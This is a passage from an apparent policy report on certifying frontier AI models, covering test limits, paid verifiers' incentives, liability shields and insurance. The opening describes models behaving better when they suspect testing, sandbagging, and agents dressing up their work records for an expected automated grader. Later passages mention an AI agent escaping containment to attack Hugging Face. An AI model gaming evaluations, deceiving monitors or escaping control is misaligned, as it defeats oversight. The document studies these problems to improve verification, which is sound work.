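All of this assumes that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. A model may notice clues that it is being tested, such as an unrealistic company name or a task with an obvious temptation, and then behave better than usual. It may also hide an ability by doing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Neither requires the model to have a long-term plan. If training rewarded good behaviour in situations that looked like tests, the model may have learned to behave well mainly in those situations.

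PulseAugur, a site that summarises AI news, lists this among METR's concerns about Anthropic's safety report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. In a related example from the Hugging Face transcripts, the agents believed that an automated marker would read the record of their work, so they worked hard to make the record look legitimate. OpenAI hadn't set up any such check.

The 3/n rule puts an upper bound on the failure rate only under the conditions of the test. If a model behaves well only under those conditions, even three million trials without a failure reveal little about its behaviour elsewhere.

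Testers can respond by making tests more realistic, comparing the results with records of ordinary use, and looking for signs in the model's internal activity that it is holding back. They can also read the model's written reasoning, though it may leave out something that matters. Apollo plans to combine several of these methods at OpenAI, checking whether training encouraged models to work against their developers, whether models have tried to do so in everyday internal use, and whether anyone would notice such attempts. Consistent results from several methods are much better evidence than a high score on one test, but they don't prove that a model is safe.

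### How a certificate ages

Suppose an auditor approves Calder's model in March as a service that answers questions. In April Calder lets it run programs and browse the internet. In May Calder loosens a filter after customers complain about needless refusals. The weights haven't changed, but the March tests no longer cover the product Calder is selling.

The certificate can become outdated even if Calder changes nothing, for example if someone builds a free tool that supplies a skill the model lacked.

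Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to state the conditions it depends on, and to lapse or drop to a lower level when one of them changes. They would have auditors check faster-changing things more often. An auditor might review how managers make decisions once or twice a year, examine each major training run or release as it happens, and use software to watch continuously for changes in the model's behaviour.

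Nobody has yet agreed on how large a change to a model should void its certificate. If every adjustment does, developers will spend their time on paperwork and may hesitate to strengthen a weak safeguard. A sensible rule would let developers make urgent safety repairs immediately and tell the auditor afterwards, but require a review before they add tools, loosen filters or train the model further. A series of changes could still each be too small to trigger a review, and the auditor would miss their combined effect unless it also compared the current product with the version it originally tested.

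### What a certificate could honestly claim today

A certifier could truthfully make several useful statements about Calder's model, provided that each came with a date and a description of the access behind it:

- **Ability:** "With the safeguards off, the model wrote working attack code for widely used programs." If the testers had failed to get any, they could report that they hadn't succeeded in three weeks, and describe what they had tried.
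- **Safeguards:** "The model refused all 30,000 of our requests for attack code." The certifier could add that the failure rate for requests drawn in the same way is probably below 1 in 10,000. It couldn't extend this figure to attackers who search for weaknesses.
- **Conduct:** "Calder ran the tests that its framework requires. We repeated a sample of them and got similar results."
- **Limits:** "We did not examine Calder's other internal models, and the company removed two passages that were important to our conclusions."
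- **Judgement:** "We think the risk of a catastrophe from this version is low, for the reasons given." This is an expert opinion, and another competent tester might disagree.

These statements would help a hospital's IT manager more than a "safe" mark would. The manager would learn that the model's hacking skill was real, that ordinary requests for attack code were unlikely to succeed, and that nobody had established how long the safeguards would hold against a determined attacker. No certifier could yet rule out that Calder had a more dangerous model in-house, or vouch that this one would behave as well outside the tests as in them.

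## Will a verifier paid by the developer be honest?

Suppose Calder wants a certificate for its new model and two verifiers bid for the work. The first asks for three weeks to test the model with its safeguards off, and has twice told a client to postpone a release. The second asks for four days, mostly to read documents, and has never told a client to postpone. Calder's managers can get an easier review by hiring the second bidder, without asking anyone to be dishonest. Other verifiers will notice who got the contract, which gives them a reason to be lenient too.

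Illinois will let developers choose their verifiers, and so would the FRONTIER Act, the federal bill that would license verifiers. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, expects good work from a competitive market of verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes", Capitol Releases reported. Weil expects competition to make verifiers lenient, because they depend on repeat business and a developer can keep looking until it finds a lenient one. He accepts that verifiers would also fear losing their licence or reputation, but thinks the pressure from developers would probably be stronger.

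A verifier's reputation can also work against the public. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the research, gives the example of American inspectors who test car exhausts. An inspector known for passing cars easily may attract more drivers.

### Honest certificates that reveal little

A certifier can leave buyers badly informed without lying. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, studied a certifier that has no competitors and chooses how much of its findings to disclose. In a range of markets, such a certifier does best by revealing only whether a product meets a minimal standard.

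Suppose five companies make heaters worth $100, $80, $60, $40 and $20 to a buyer, after subtracting the cost of likely injuries. Each company knows which heater it makes, but this time buyers don't believe anything the companies publish. They assume that a heater without a certificate is the worst one, and offer $20 for it. The only certifier sells a certificate that says only that it has examined the heater. If all five companies buy one, buyers still can't tell the heaters apart, so they pay the average value of $60. The certificate raises each company's price by $40, so the certifier can charge each company almost $40 and collect nearly $200 in total.

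The verifier would earn less by publishing each heater's true value for the same fee. The company with the worst heater would pay nothing for that, and the next worst would pay at most $20. The verifier could collect just under $120 at most, for example by charging just under $40, which three companies would pay.

Pollrich and Strausz (2023), in *The irrelevance of fee structures for certification*, show that the certifier profits from vagueness because it charges everyone the same fee. If the fee could depend on the result, the certifier could publish every result in full, charge the five companies $80, $60, $40, $20 and nothing, and still earn $200. California's SB 813 bans fees that depend on the result, as does the FRONTIER Act for compliance auditors. In this model, such a ban makes certificates less informative.

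The ban is still sensible because a real verifier, unlike the certifier in the model, could falsify results, and it would be tempted to give more good grades if it earned more for them. But legislators who fix the fee should also specify what the verifier must publish. Otherwise, it may sell every developer the same uninformative pass.

Competition between certifiers could help. Lizzeri found that it can lead them to reveal everything, which supports Freedman's view. *Two-Sided Reputation in Certification Markets* (2017) finds that a second certifier disciplines the first when each seller hires only one, but can make matters worse when sellers hold several certificates. Dranove and Jin point out that if a seller can apply to several certifiers and show buyers only the best result, the published results will be too favourable even if every certifier is unbiased. A developer should therefore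 have to disclose every assessment it commissions, including any it cancels partway through.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on paid auditors comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996 the state has required its more polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit. Most of these plants hire a private firm, which visits three times a year, measures pollution in the air and waste water, and reports to the state regulator.

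*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, on 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to a new audit system and left the other 240 under the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
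| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) | A central pool, 45,000 rupees |
| Who checked the auditor | Hardly anyone | Engineering colleges, which repeated 20 percent of the readings without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, a fee of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how well the auditor's readings matched the colleges' |

A proper audit cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical plant. Auditors who charged 24,000 probably skipped some measurements and made up the figures.

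Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups. Under the old system, 29 percent of auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was within the legal limit. For particulates, a harmful air pollutant, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit when 59 percent did, according to a summary by Duflo and colleagues. They reported nearly three-quarters of plants as just below the limit, where a plant looks legal without looking suspiciously clean, when only 19 percent were in that range.

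The new system made auditors 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came from the rules rather than from a change of auditors.

Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28 percent according to the summary. Nearly all of the drop came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because of how the regulator enforced the limit. When its own inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70 percent of cases. For plants less than 50 percent over, it did so in under 10 percent. Managers seem to have cleaned up where an honest report was likely to bring a heavy penalty. In Illinois,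 where a bad audit will carry no automatic penalty, honest auditors might change developers' behaviour less.

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed, but two results suggest that the accuracy payments and the rechecks helped. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy payments began, and auditors whose work the colleges had recently rechecked also became more accurate at plants they audited under the old system. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher pay alone would have achieved much, because an auditor whose work wasn't checked could take the money without reporting more accurately.

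The researchers tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought $7,300 in benefits from lower pollution. Gujarat adopted the system in January 2015.

The Gujarat auditors reported false pollution readings even though anyone with the right equipment could have caught them. AI verifiers would have more room to be lenient, because their conclusions are matters of judgement. Their work is harder to repeat than a pollution reading, since two good teams can disagree about a model.

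### Credit ratings when a competitor grew

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to default, and the borrower pays for the grade. Moody's and Standard & Poor's long dominated the business, but a third agency, Fitch, went from issuing fewer than one in ten ratings in a typical industry in 1997 to about a third by 2007.

Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, compared industries where Fitch had grown quickly with those where it had not. As Fitch's share rose, the two older agencies gave higher grades and the grades became less accurate, although many policymakers had hoped that competition would improve ratings. In one estimate, where Fitch had a small share, companies that Standard & Poor's graded as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it graded as safe, compared with 2.2 times where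 Fitch had a large share.

This evidence is weaker than Gujarat's because Fitch wasn't assigned to industries at random. Becker and Milbourn did examine the obvious alternative explanations. Companies' accounts predicted defaults just as well in the industries where Fitch grew fastest, so defaults don't seem to have been harder to predict there. Moody's and Standard & Poor's rated almost every corporate bond that Fitch did, so borrowers can't simply have dropped the stricter agencies.

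The results fit an explanation based on reputation. A rating agency turns down easy money today to protect the profits its good name will bring later. If a competitor will take some of those profits, the good name is worth less and the agency has less reason to be strict. Reputation was already a weak check on rating agencies, because defaults are rare and can come years after the rating. Catastrophes caused by AI would be rarer still, so a careless verifier could keep its good name for a long time.

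### The PIP breast implants

A European breast implant scandal shows how a paid certifier can miss a danger for years. Under European law, a private body chosen and paid by the manufacturer had to certify implants before sale. The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company. For years, PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel.

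TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, which gave PIP's staff time to hide the evidence. French government inspectors discovered the industrial silicone in 2010, after surgeons reported ruptured implants. By then about 300,000 women worldwide had PIP implants. A French court sentenced the company's founder to four years in prison for fraud.

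TÜV Rheinland maintained that PIP had deceived it, and French courts disagreed about whether it had been negligent. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test the devices or read the manufacturer's business records, although they had to act on signs that something was wrong. The case therefore doesn't prove that TÜV Rheinland was lenient with a customer. But a certifier that competes for manufacturers' business has little reason to insist on surprise visits if the law doesn't require them. The EU now requires surprise visits at least once every five years.

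PIP's purchase records would have shown that it was buying too little medical gel for the number of implants it sold. An AI verifier could similarly compare a developer's computing bills with the training runs it has declared. The verifier would need access to the developer's accounts as well as to the model.

### Licences, ownership and fees

Most of the laws and bills try to keep verifiers honest with a licence or designation that officials can withdraw. Gujarat already had such a system before the experiment. Its regulator recertified auditors every two years and could strike off any who filed false reports. An audit firm couldn't work for the same plant more than three years in a row, and each team could audit at most 15 plants a year. False reports were common anyway, because hardly anyone checked. The regulator trusted the audits so little that its own review was mostly a formality.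 The threat of losing a licence is probably worth having, but Gujarat's experience suggests it does little unless someone checks the auditors' work.

Rules on ownership and side business address a different danger, which is that a verifier may have other financial ties to the developer. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while also selling it consulting services, and the firm collapsed after Enron's fraud came to light. In 2002 Congress restricted the services that auditors may sell to companies they audit. California's AB 1405 and the FRONTIER Act contain broadly similar independence rules. These rules prevent a verifier from having a second financial reason to please the developer, but the verifier still wants next year's contract.

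Illinois will also make auditors disclose their conflicts of interest. Dranove and Jin cite research suggesting that such disclosure can backfire. People who learn that an adviser is biased don't discount the advice enough, and the adviser may feel freer to exaggerate after disclosing the bias.

Better evidence supports paying the verifier from a central fund, as part of the Gujarat package. A central fund alone would achieve less, because the developer could still choose the most lenient verifier.

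A developer can influence a verifier through access as well as money. METR worked at OpenAI without payment but still depended on developers' goodwill for access. Paying verifiers from a central fund wouldn't remove this dependence, but a legal right of access would.

### Letting the government choose

In August 2026, ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposed that the government assign some of the verifiers. The plan has three phases, and each area of risk, such as cyberattacks, moves to the next phase only when the regulator certifies that there are enough accredited verifiers for it.

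1. Government examiners do all the work, because "no healthy" market of verifiers exists yet.
2. The government and a verifier of the developer's choice each examine the developer.
3. Two verifiers examine the developer, which chooses one while the government assigns the other.

Developers would pay into a fund that the regulator runs. The plan also limits how much of a verifier's revenue may come from one developer, makes verifiers rotate, and restricts staff from moving between verifiers and developers. Verifiers would check only whether a developer follows its framework. The government would always decide whether the framework is good enough, and it would keep doing some of the examinations itself in every phase.

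Assigning verifiers is the remedy closest to what worked in Gujarat, but under ARI's proposal the developer would still pick one of the two. An advantage of using two verifiers is that a marked difference between their assessments would prompt a review. If Calder's chosen verifier found nothing and the assigned one found weak safeguards, officials would know to examine those safeguards. Under ARI's proposal, the difference could affect a verifier's accreditation only if the review found bad faith.

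Developers could fairly object that an assigned verifier needs time to become useful. METR's team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic to answer one question about the pace of its research. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to learn a client's business, so a verifier might stay for two or three years before rotating. Developers will also worry about showing secrets to a verifier they didn't choose. The regulator could let them reject a verifier for a specific security reason without letting them pick the replacement.

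### Would a capable government need verifiers?

Weil raises a serious objection to any scheme that relies on officials to keep verifiers honest. To police verifiers, the government needs enough expertise to question their technical judgements and enough independence to resist powerful companies. A government with both, he argues, would have much less reason to use private verifiers.

The usual reply is that checking a sample takes less work than doing every assessment. In Gujarat the colleges repeated only a fifth of the readings. Suppose a verifier gains G by writing a lenient report, there is a chance q that someone rechecks it, a recheck exposes leniency with probability d, and exposure costs the verifier L. Leniency doesn't pay if

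q × d × L > G.

If a lenient report wins the verifier a $1 million contract and exposure would cost it $10 million in future fees, rechecking a fifth of reports creates an expected loss of $2 million, provided that rechecks always catch leniency. That is enough to deter a verifier that cares only about money. But if rechecks catch it only half the time, the expected loss falls to $1 million, which equals the value of the contract, so the verifier breaks even on average by being lenient.

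Rechecking therefore saves labour, but Weil is right that it still takes expertise. The government would need at least one team as good as the verifiers' own. ARI accepts this and argues that the government's limit is "volume, not competence". It expects the number of developers, modified models and areas of risk to grow beyond what federal examiners could cover alone.

There are currently few assessments to check. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers. If each had two verifier's reports a year, there would be ten in total. A one-fifth sample would be two reports, and a team able to redo those two properly might manage all ten with some more staff. The institute suggests that at this scale government assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. The argument for sampling will become stronger if the number of assessments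 grows as ARI expects.

Some work is also easier to recheck. An official can confirm that Calder kept a promise. But under the FRONTIER Act, the question would be whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and rechecking the answer would produce only a second opinion.

Officials can partly avoid this difficulty by setting a test with a known answer. Many American motor vehicle departments test exhaust inspectors anonymously. A government could similarly hide a dangerous ability or a weak safeguard in a model, give the model to a verifier, and see whether the verifier reported the problem. A developer would have to help, since the verifier would have to believe the assignment was ordinary. The test would measure the verifier's skill and honesty without officials having to judge how dangerous a real model is.

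The people who do the rechecking may also become too friendly with those they check. Duflo and colleagues warn that this could weaken the Gujarat system over time. One protection was that the colleges doing the rechecking there weren't allowed to audit the same class of plants, so they had no business to win from them.

### Publishing the results

Under the FRONTIER Act, the public would see a summary and a redacted copy of each verifier's report. Publication helps outsiders notice a verifier that never finds anything wrong, and it limits the vagueness that Lizzeri's certifier profits from. But it doesn't guarantee accuracy. Credit ratings got worse even though they were public. Becker and Milbourn could show the decline because they had a record of which companies later defaulted, and AI verification has no such record. Publication would be more useful if it included the results of rechecks,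 so that a developer's customers could see how often each verifier was wrong.

A voluntary scheme can also demand too much detail. Asseyer and Weksler (2024), in *Certification Design with Common Values*, modelled a certifier that sells very precise results. It charges a high fee, so only some sellers buy, and those with bad results can hide them and look like sellers that never applied. A regulator who wants buyers to know as much as possible may do better with a cruder certificate that every seller gets. They note that the simple Energy Star label covers 96 percent of the American dishwasher market, while credit ratings, which have around 20 grades, cover only about half of American municipal bonds. These figures are consistent with the theory but don't prove it. The problem could arise in California, where no developer has to hire a verifier, but not under a law that makes assessment and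 publication compulsory.

The FRONTIER Act would also require the head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report on verifiers every year. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the report would cover the state of the market, verifiers' independence from the AI industry, and how to preserve that independence. There is no evidence that such reports make verifiers more honest. This one could still reveal, for example, that a verifier earned most of its income from a single developer, though Congress might have to change the law to address that.

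### Five developers and a handful of verifiers

The small number of developers weakens several of these remedies. A verifier that works for two developers loses half its income if one of them leaves, so it has a strong reason to keep both happy. Limiting the share of income a verifier can get from one developer is also hard. If the limit is 25 percent and the verifier has no other customers, it needs at least four developers as clients. In a market of five developers that each hire one verifier, only one such firm could exist, and developers would have no alternative to it. ARI would adjust the limit to the size of the market. Verifiers could also earn money elsewhere, for example by testing AI systems for banks or hospitals.

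Random assignment does little good if there are only two firms to draw from, especially if their staff used to work for the developers or hope to do so later. Duflo and colleagues note that concentration can help, because a firm with few competitors has more to lose from a damaged reputation. But they add that in recent American experience, even very concentrated markets haven't kept reports reliable without oversight.

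Officials may also hesitate to revoke a licence when the other verifiers have no spare staff, since developers legally required to hire a verifier would be unable to find one. A milder penalty would be to pay inaccurate verifiers less, as Gujarat did with its auditors. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500, so the worst auditors earned a third less than the best but stayed in business. A regulator that paid AI verifiers from a central fund could do the same, or give an inaccurate verifier's next assignment to someone else.

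## Should certification protect developers from lawsuits, or should insurers certify?

A certificate can change who pays for the harm a model does. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy researcher Dean Ball proposed protecting certified developers from most lawsuits over what their customers do with a model. Weil wants developers to stay liable and carry insurance, so that the insurer loses money if it judges the risk badly.

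### How a negligence claim would work

Suppose a criminal gets past the safeguards on Calder's model and uses its attack code to shut down a hospital's computers, which costs the hospital $20 million. The criminal has no money, so the hospital sues Calder.

The hospital would have to prove that Calder owed it a duty of care, that Calder took less care than a reasonable developer would have, and that this caused the loss. Calder would reply that the criminal chose the target, and perhaps that the hospital had put off a security update. Courts can divide the blame, and an analysis by the California Legislature explains that a claimant's compensation then falls in proportion to other parties' fault but doesn't necessarily disappear. Under California's *AB 316*, which became law in October 2025, a developer can no longer argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but it keeps its other defences.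 That rule would matter more if an AI agent had attacked the hospital without a criminal directing it.

Calder's disclosures could help the hospital. If Calder admitted in its transparency report that the model could exploit serious flaws and that the safeguards were uncertain, it could hardly claim that nobody foresaw such an attack. If Calder promised ten days of outside testing in its framework and stopped after four, the hospital could present the broken promise as evidence of carelessness. But Calder could also use the same documents to show that it tested seriously and warned people.

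A certificate would usually help Calder, because it shows that outside experts approved its precautions. But the hospital could use it against Calder if the verifier had listed a weakness that Calder never fixed. Neither side would need a new law to use the certificate in court. The Consumer Attorneys of California, a group of lawyers who represent injured people, pointed out in 2025 that courts already consider whether a defendant followed industry standards.

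### Ball's proposal

Under Ball's plan, a legislature would set up a commission of appointed outsiders and officials who know about AI. The commission would license several private bodies with technical and legal expertise and no ties to the industry. Each body would write its own safety and security standards. A developer could choose one of these bodies to certify it and audit it every year. In return, nobody could sue the developer in tort, the branch of law that includes negligence, over harm from other people's misuse of its models.

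A developer would lose the protection by acting recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or if the private body withdrew the certificate. The protection wouldn't block claims under statutes such as consumer protection law, or claims over the developer's own use of a model. Ball says OpenAI, for example, should be liable if one of its models escaped from a test and defrauded strangers. The protection he proposes therefore wouldn't have covered the attack on Hugging Face a year later. It would protect Calder from the hospital's claim, unless the hospital could show that releasing the model despite the security team's doubts was grossly negligent.

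Ball's main reason is that AI is becoming a basic technology like electricity or the telephone. The victims of a telephone fraud can't sue the phone company. Negligence depends on what harm a company could reasonably have foreseen. He argues that almost any human act is a foreseeable use of general intelligence, so the developer's liability would have no clear limit. He also expects claimants to sue the richest company involved, even if another was more to blame. Judges and juries without technical expertise would then set the first AI safety standards, in whichever cases happened to reach trial. One bad ruling could set American developers back months in their competition with China.

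A phone company can't build a telephone that refuses to carry a fraudulent call, but Calder can train its model to refuse requests for attack code, test the refusals and watch for suspicious users. This difference weakens the telephone comparison. Ball acknowledges that many of the industries with this protection are among the most heavily regulated in America. In his plan, the certificate takes the place of that regulation, so the comparison supports a liability shield only if the certificate is hard to earn.

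His safeguard against lenient verifiers is a collective penalty. If the commission found a verifier negligent, it could revoke the verifier's licence, and every developer the verifier had certified would lose its protection. A careful developer would therefore have a reason to avoid a verifier known for passing careless ones. The routine audits could also check verifiers' independence, and the law could require their staff to sell shares in AI companies or limit how many staff come from the industry.

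The collective penalty may be too severe for officials to use. Ball told readers of his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that revocation is very expensive for a state and that the harm would have to be "quite bad" to justify it. There are only about five frontier developers, so one revocation could expose half the industry to lawsuits.

Ball also describes milder versions of the shield. It could apply only to incidents below a set size, for example $500 million in property damage. Above that, the law could presume that the developer had taken reasonable care but let claimants prove otherwise, or it could give no protection. Applying the threshold would require someone to estimate the damage before the lawsuit that normally establishes it.

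### California's abandoned shield

Ball was a fellow at Fathom, the group that sponsored California's SB 813. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill's first version, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), notes that Fathom hoped to become one of the verifiers.

That version offered more protection than Ball had proposed. If a verifier had certified a model at the time of an injury, the certificate was a complete defence to claims for personal injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct. The defence covered more than misuse by customers, and it protected companies that used the model as well as its developer. The committee imagined a company that puts certified self-driving software in its cars despite noticing serious safety problems. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could sue neither the company nor the developer.

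The committee objected that immunity would remove the reason to keep looking for dangers after certification. A company might prefer not to examine a certified product, so that nobody could show the company had caused harm on purpose. Consumer groups added that a developer would keep its protection while the Attorney General was still removing a bad verifier.

At the hearing on 29 April 2025, the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defence with a presumption that the developer had taken due care, which a claimant could overcome with evidence. Even this version stalled in May, and by June 2026 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed no protection from lawsuits among the bill's provisions.

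Legislators weakened the shield because of the objections from the committee, trial lawyers and consumer groups, and the same objections probably explain why they later removed it. The shield had also failed to win over the companies it was meant to attract. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet opposed the bill even when it offered near-total immunity, partly because they found its criteria vague and thought it gave industry too small a role. The bill therefore lost little support when legislators removed the shield.

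### What a certificate can do in court

A legislature can choose how much a certificate counts. The table applies the main options to the hospital's claim.

| Legal effect | What happens to the claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full immunity | It fails unless the hospital proves one of the exceptions | SB 813 in March 2025; Ball's proposal, for misuse by customers |
| Presumption of reasonable care | The court assumes Calder was careful until the hospital produces evidence that it wasn't | SB 813 in May 2025 |
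| Admissible evidence only | The court weighs the certificate with everything else | Connecticut, in private lawsuits |
| None | The court disregards the certificate | Connecticut, in cases that the state brings |

A presumption protects developers less than one might expect from the name. The hospital already has to prove that Calder was careless, and SB 813 would have let the hospital overcome the presumption with any admissible evidence the court found contrary to it. A law that required unusually strong evidence to overcome the presumption would protect developers much more.

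Connecticut has enacted the weaker middle option. Section 47 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) sets up a pilot programme that runs from 1 October 2027 to 31 March 2031. The Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five verifiers. Each applicant proposes which harms it will cover, what level of risk is acceptable and how it will measure success. Under the Act, the applicants write the first draft of the safety standards, although Fathom describes the verifiers as checking products against standards "set by the state".

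A developer can use its certificate only when a private party sues over personal injury or property damage and the alleged harm falls within the verifier's approved scope. If Calder's verifier were approved only for leaks of personal data, the certificate wouldn't help Calder against the hospital. The Attorney General and state agencies can bring enforcement cases without the court seeing the certificate. The Act creates no presumption in private lawsuits, so a jury could accept that Calder was certified and still find it negligent.

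These rules don't apply if the developer acted recklessly, materially misled the verifier or failed to make a correction the verifier required. Read literally, this awkwardly drafted exception also lifts the ban on using the certificate in state cases, which would reward a reckless developer. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research, in *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026), interprets it more sensibly, as making the certificate inadmissible. Under that reading, a judge may have to decide whether Calder was reckless before the jury can hear that it was certified.

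Weil says certification in Connecticut would help companies in court but not shield them entirely. The help is small because a court might well have considered a good certificate even without the Act. The state will evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028 and report how many companies took part, which should show whether developers will pay for such a small benefit.

### Does a shield make developers safer?

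Suppose a monitoring system would cost Calder $2 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a $100 million attack from 5 percent to 1 percent, preventing an average of $4 million of harm a year. If Calder has to pay for that harm, it saves money by buying the system. With a shield, it saves nothing by buying it unless the verifier's standard requires monitoring. Weil objects that a shield replaces a broad incentive to reduce risk by any worthwhile means with a narrow incentive to earn the shield. Ball's exception for gross negligence would preserve some of the broad incentive, but skipping one useful precaution is seldom grossly negligent.

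Supporters answer that a voluntary scheme needs to give developers a reason to join. Ball thinks some would stay out if the law offered only a presumption, and the scheme provides no outside check on developers that stay out. With a shield, a company also knows in advance what it must do, whereas under negligence law it might learn years later that a jury expected more. The academics and civil society experts who supported SB 813 in 2025 also argued that legal clarity would encourage people to trust and adopt AI.

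The argument about participation has lost force since Illinois made audits compulsory without offering a shield. Legal certainty is a real benefit, but under Ball's plan it would come at the victim's expense, and the hospital would bear its own $20 million loss. Ball notes that about half the compensation in tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85 percent under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries. A similar fund for AI, financed by certified developers, would answer much of the objection that victims bear the loss, but he doesn't propose one.

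Ball also doubts that lawsuits prevent catastrophes. He wrote in Hyperdimensional that companies tend to ignore risks that would bankrupt them anyway. If he is right, a shield for incidents below $500 million removes liability where it works best, since large developers could pay for those incidents and so have a reason to prevent them. He answers that courts would handle the smaller cases badly and could seriously damage AI development for little gain in safety.

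### Weil's alternative: compulsory insurance

Weil would require frontier developers to carry liability insurance. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay, much as states do for car insurance. Insurers would assess developers using their own specialists or independent testers, and could make safety rules a condition of cover and keep checking throughout the policy. If a dangerous model passed, an insurer would have to pay the hospital, while a verifier paid by Calder would lose little.

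Fire insurers backed UL for this reason. Weil's modern example is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund. It rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians, who don't choose the car but whose injuries the insurers may have to pay for.

The premium would also give developers a reason to let testers in, because an insurer would charge more for a model it couldn't assess. A disclosure law can discourage a company from running tests that might reveal hazards, but under Weil's plan a company that skipped those tests would pay a higher premium.

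Ball objects that insurers don't want this business. He told readers of Hyperdimensional in 2025 that nobody could model the risks without much more data from real use. One reader replied that certifiers would have the same problem. Weil answers that an insurer needs only a price at which it is willing to offer coverage, and that price can be high when there is little evidence. Insurers covered satellites before any had been lost, and nuclear reactors before any had melted down. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and underwriters at Lloyd's now cover losses from chatbot errors. These AI policies are much smaller than the ones Weil has in mind, but they show that insurers will enter the market without a long record of claims. Weil considers it a sign that the system is working if a developer can't afford the premium for a risky project.

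Insurers would care only about harm that courts make developers pay for. If victims of misuse won a quarter of their cases, a $20 million attack would cost the insurer $5 million on average, and the insurer would base the premium on $5 million. Compulsory insurance therefore works best alongside strong liability. It would make little sense with Ball's shield, because a shielded developer would have almost no misuse claims to insure.

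### Why the premium ignores the largest losses

Suppose Calder buys a policy that pays at most $1 billion a year. Each year there is a 2 percent chance of a serious attack that costs $200 million, and a 0.1 percent chance of a catastrophe that costs $50 billion. Assume that courts always hold Calder liable, and leave out the insurer's expenses and profit.

| Event | Yearly chance | Loss | Average yearly harm | Average yearly cost to the insurer |
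|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attack | 2% | $200 million | $4 million | $4 million |
| Catastrophe | 0.1% | $50 billion | $50 million | $1 million |
| Total | | | $54 million | $5 million |

The insurer pays the loss or the cap, whichever is smaller, so the fair premium is the average payout. Here that is $5 million, less than a tenth of the average harm. If the catastrophe cost $500 billion instead, the average harm would rise to $504 million a year, but the premium would stay the same.

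Suppose a safeguard would halve the chance of the catastrophe. It would prevent $25 million of harm in an average year but lower Calder's premium by only $500,000. If the company is worth $5 billion, the smaller chance of bankruptcy would be worth another $2.5 million a year to Calder. Calder would therefore gain only $3 million a year from the safeguard, and would refuse to spend $10 million a year on it even though it is worth $25 million to the public.

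A higher cap helps only as long as the insurer can pay. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and accepts that no private insurer could cover an AI catastrophe on that scale. He concedes that an insurer has no more at stake in such risks than a paid auditor.

### Weil's answers on extreme risks

Weil first argues that many precautions prevent both small and large disasters. The weak containment that allowed the attack on Hugging Face could also allow a much worse incident, so an insurer that demanded better containment to avoid ordinary claims would reduce the extreme risk too. The argument is plausible for escapes and stolen models but less so for biological weapons, since a filter that blocks help with making them may never prevent an ordinary claim.

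He would also pool the developers' liability. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, an accident at one American nuclear reactor can lead to charges on every licensed reactor. If five AI developers each had to contribute up to $5 billion after a catastrophe, up to $25 billion would be available to victims, and each developer would have a reason to worry about careless rivals. But if one developer's carelessness caused the catastrophe, the other four would pay four-fifths of the bill. They would also need to know what the careless developer was doing, and Ball warns that rivals who share safety information directly risk breaking antitrust law. An insurer or a verifier might have to pass the information between them.

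For still larger losses, the government could share the cost, as it does for terrorism under a law that limits total payouts to $100 billion a year. Congress could choose a different limit for AI. This would compensate more victims but give developers little extra reason to be careful, unless the government charged them for this coverage.

Weil's most unusual suggestion is to make developers pay for near misses. Suppose one of Calder's agents breaks into a power company's control system, and engineers stop it after $1 million of damage. If a court decided that the incident had a 1 percent chance of becoming a $50 billion catastrophe, it could add $500 million in punitive damages. Calder could probably pay that, so it would bear the cost of the risk before any catastrophe happened. But the court would need a credible estimate of that probability, and expert witnesses could easily differ by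 a factor of ten.

Finally, insurers would have to disclose their risk assessments and would be liable for false ones. They already file their prices and policy terms with state regulators. A regulator could then see that Calder's insurer put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 percent, even though the premium barely reflected it. But an insurer whose losses are capped at $1 billion has little reason to investigate that figure closely, and a careless estimate is harder to punish than a false one. Weil would keep public oversight for the risks that premiums don't reflect, but that would require expert officials, and he doubts a government could easily find such officials to supervise verifiers.

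## Could government test the models itself?

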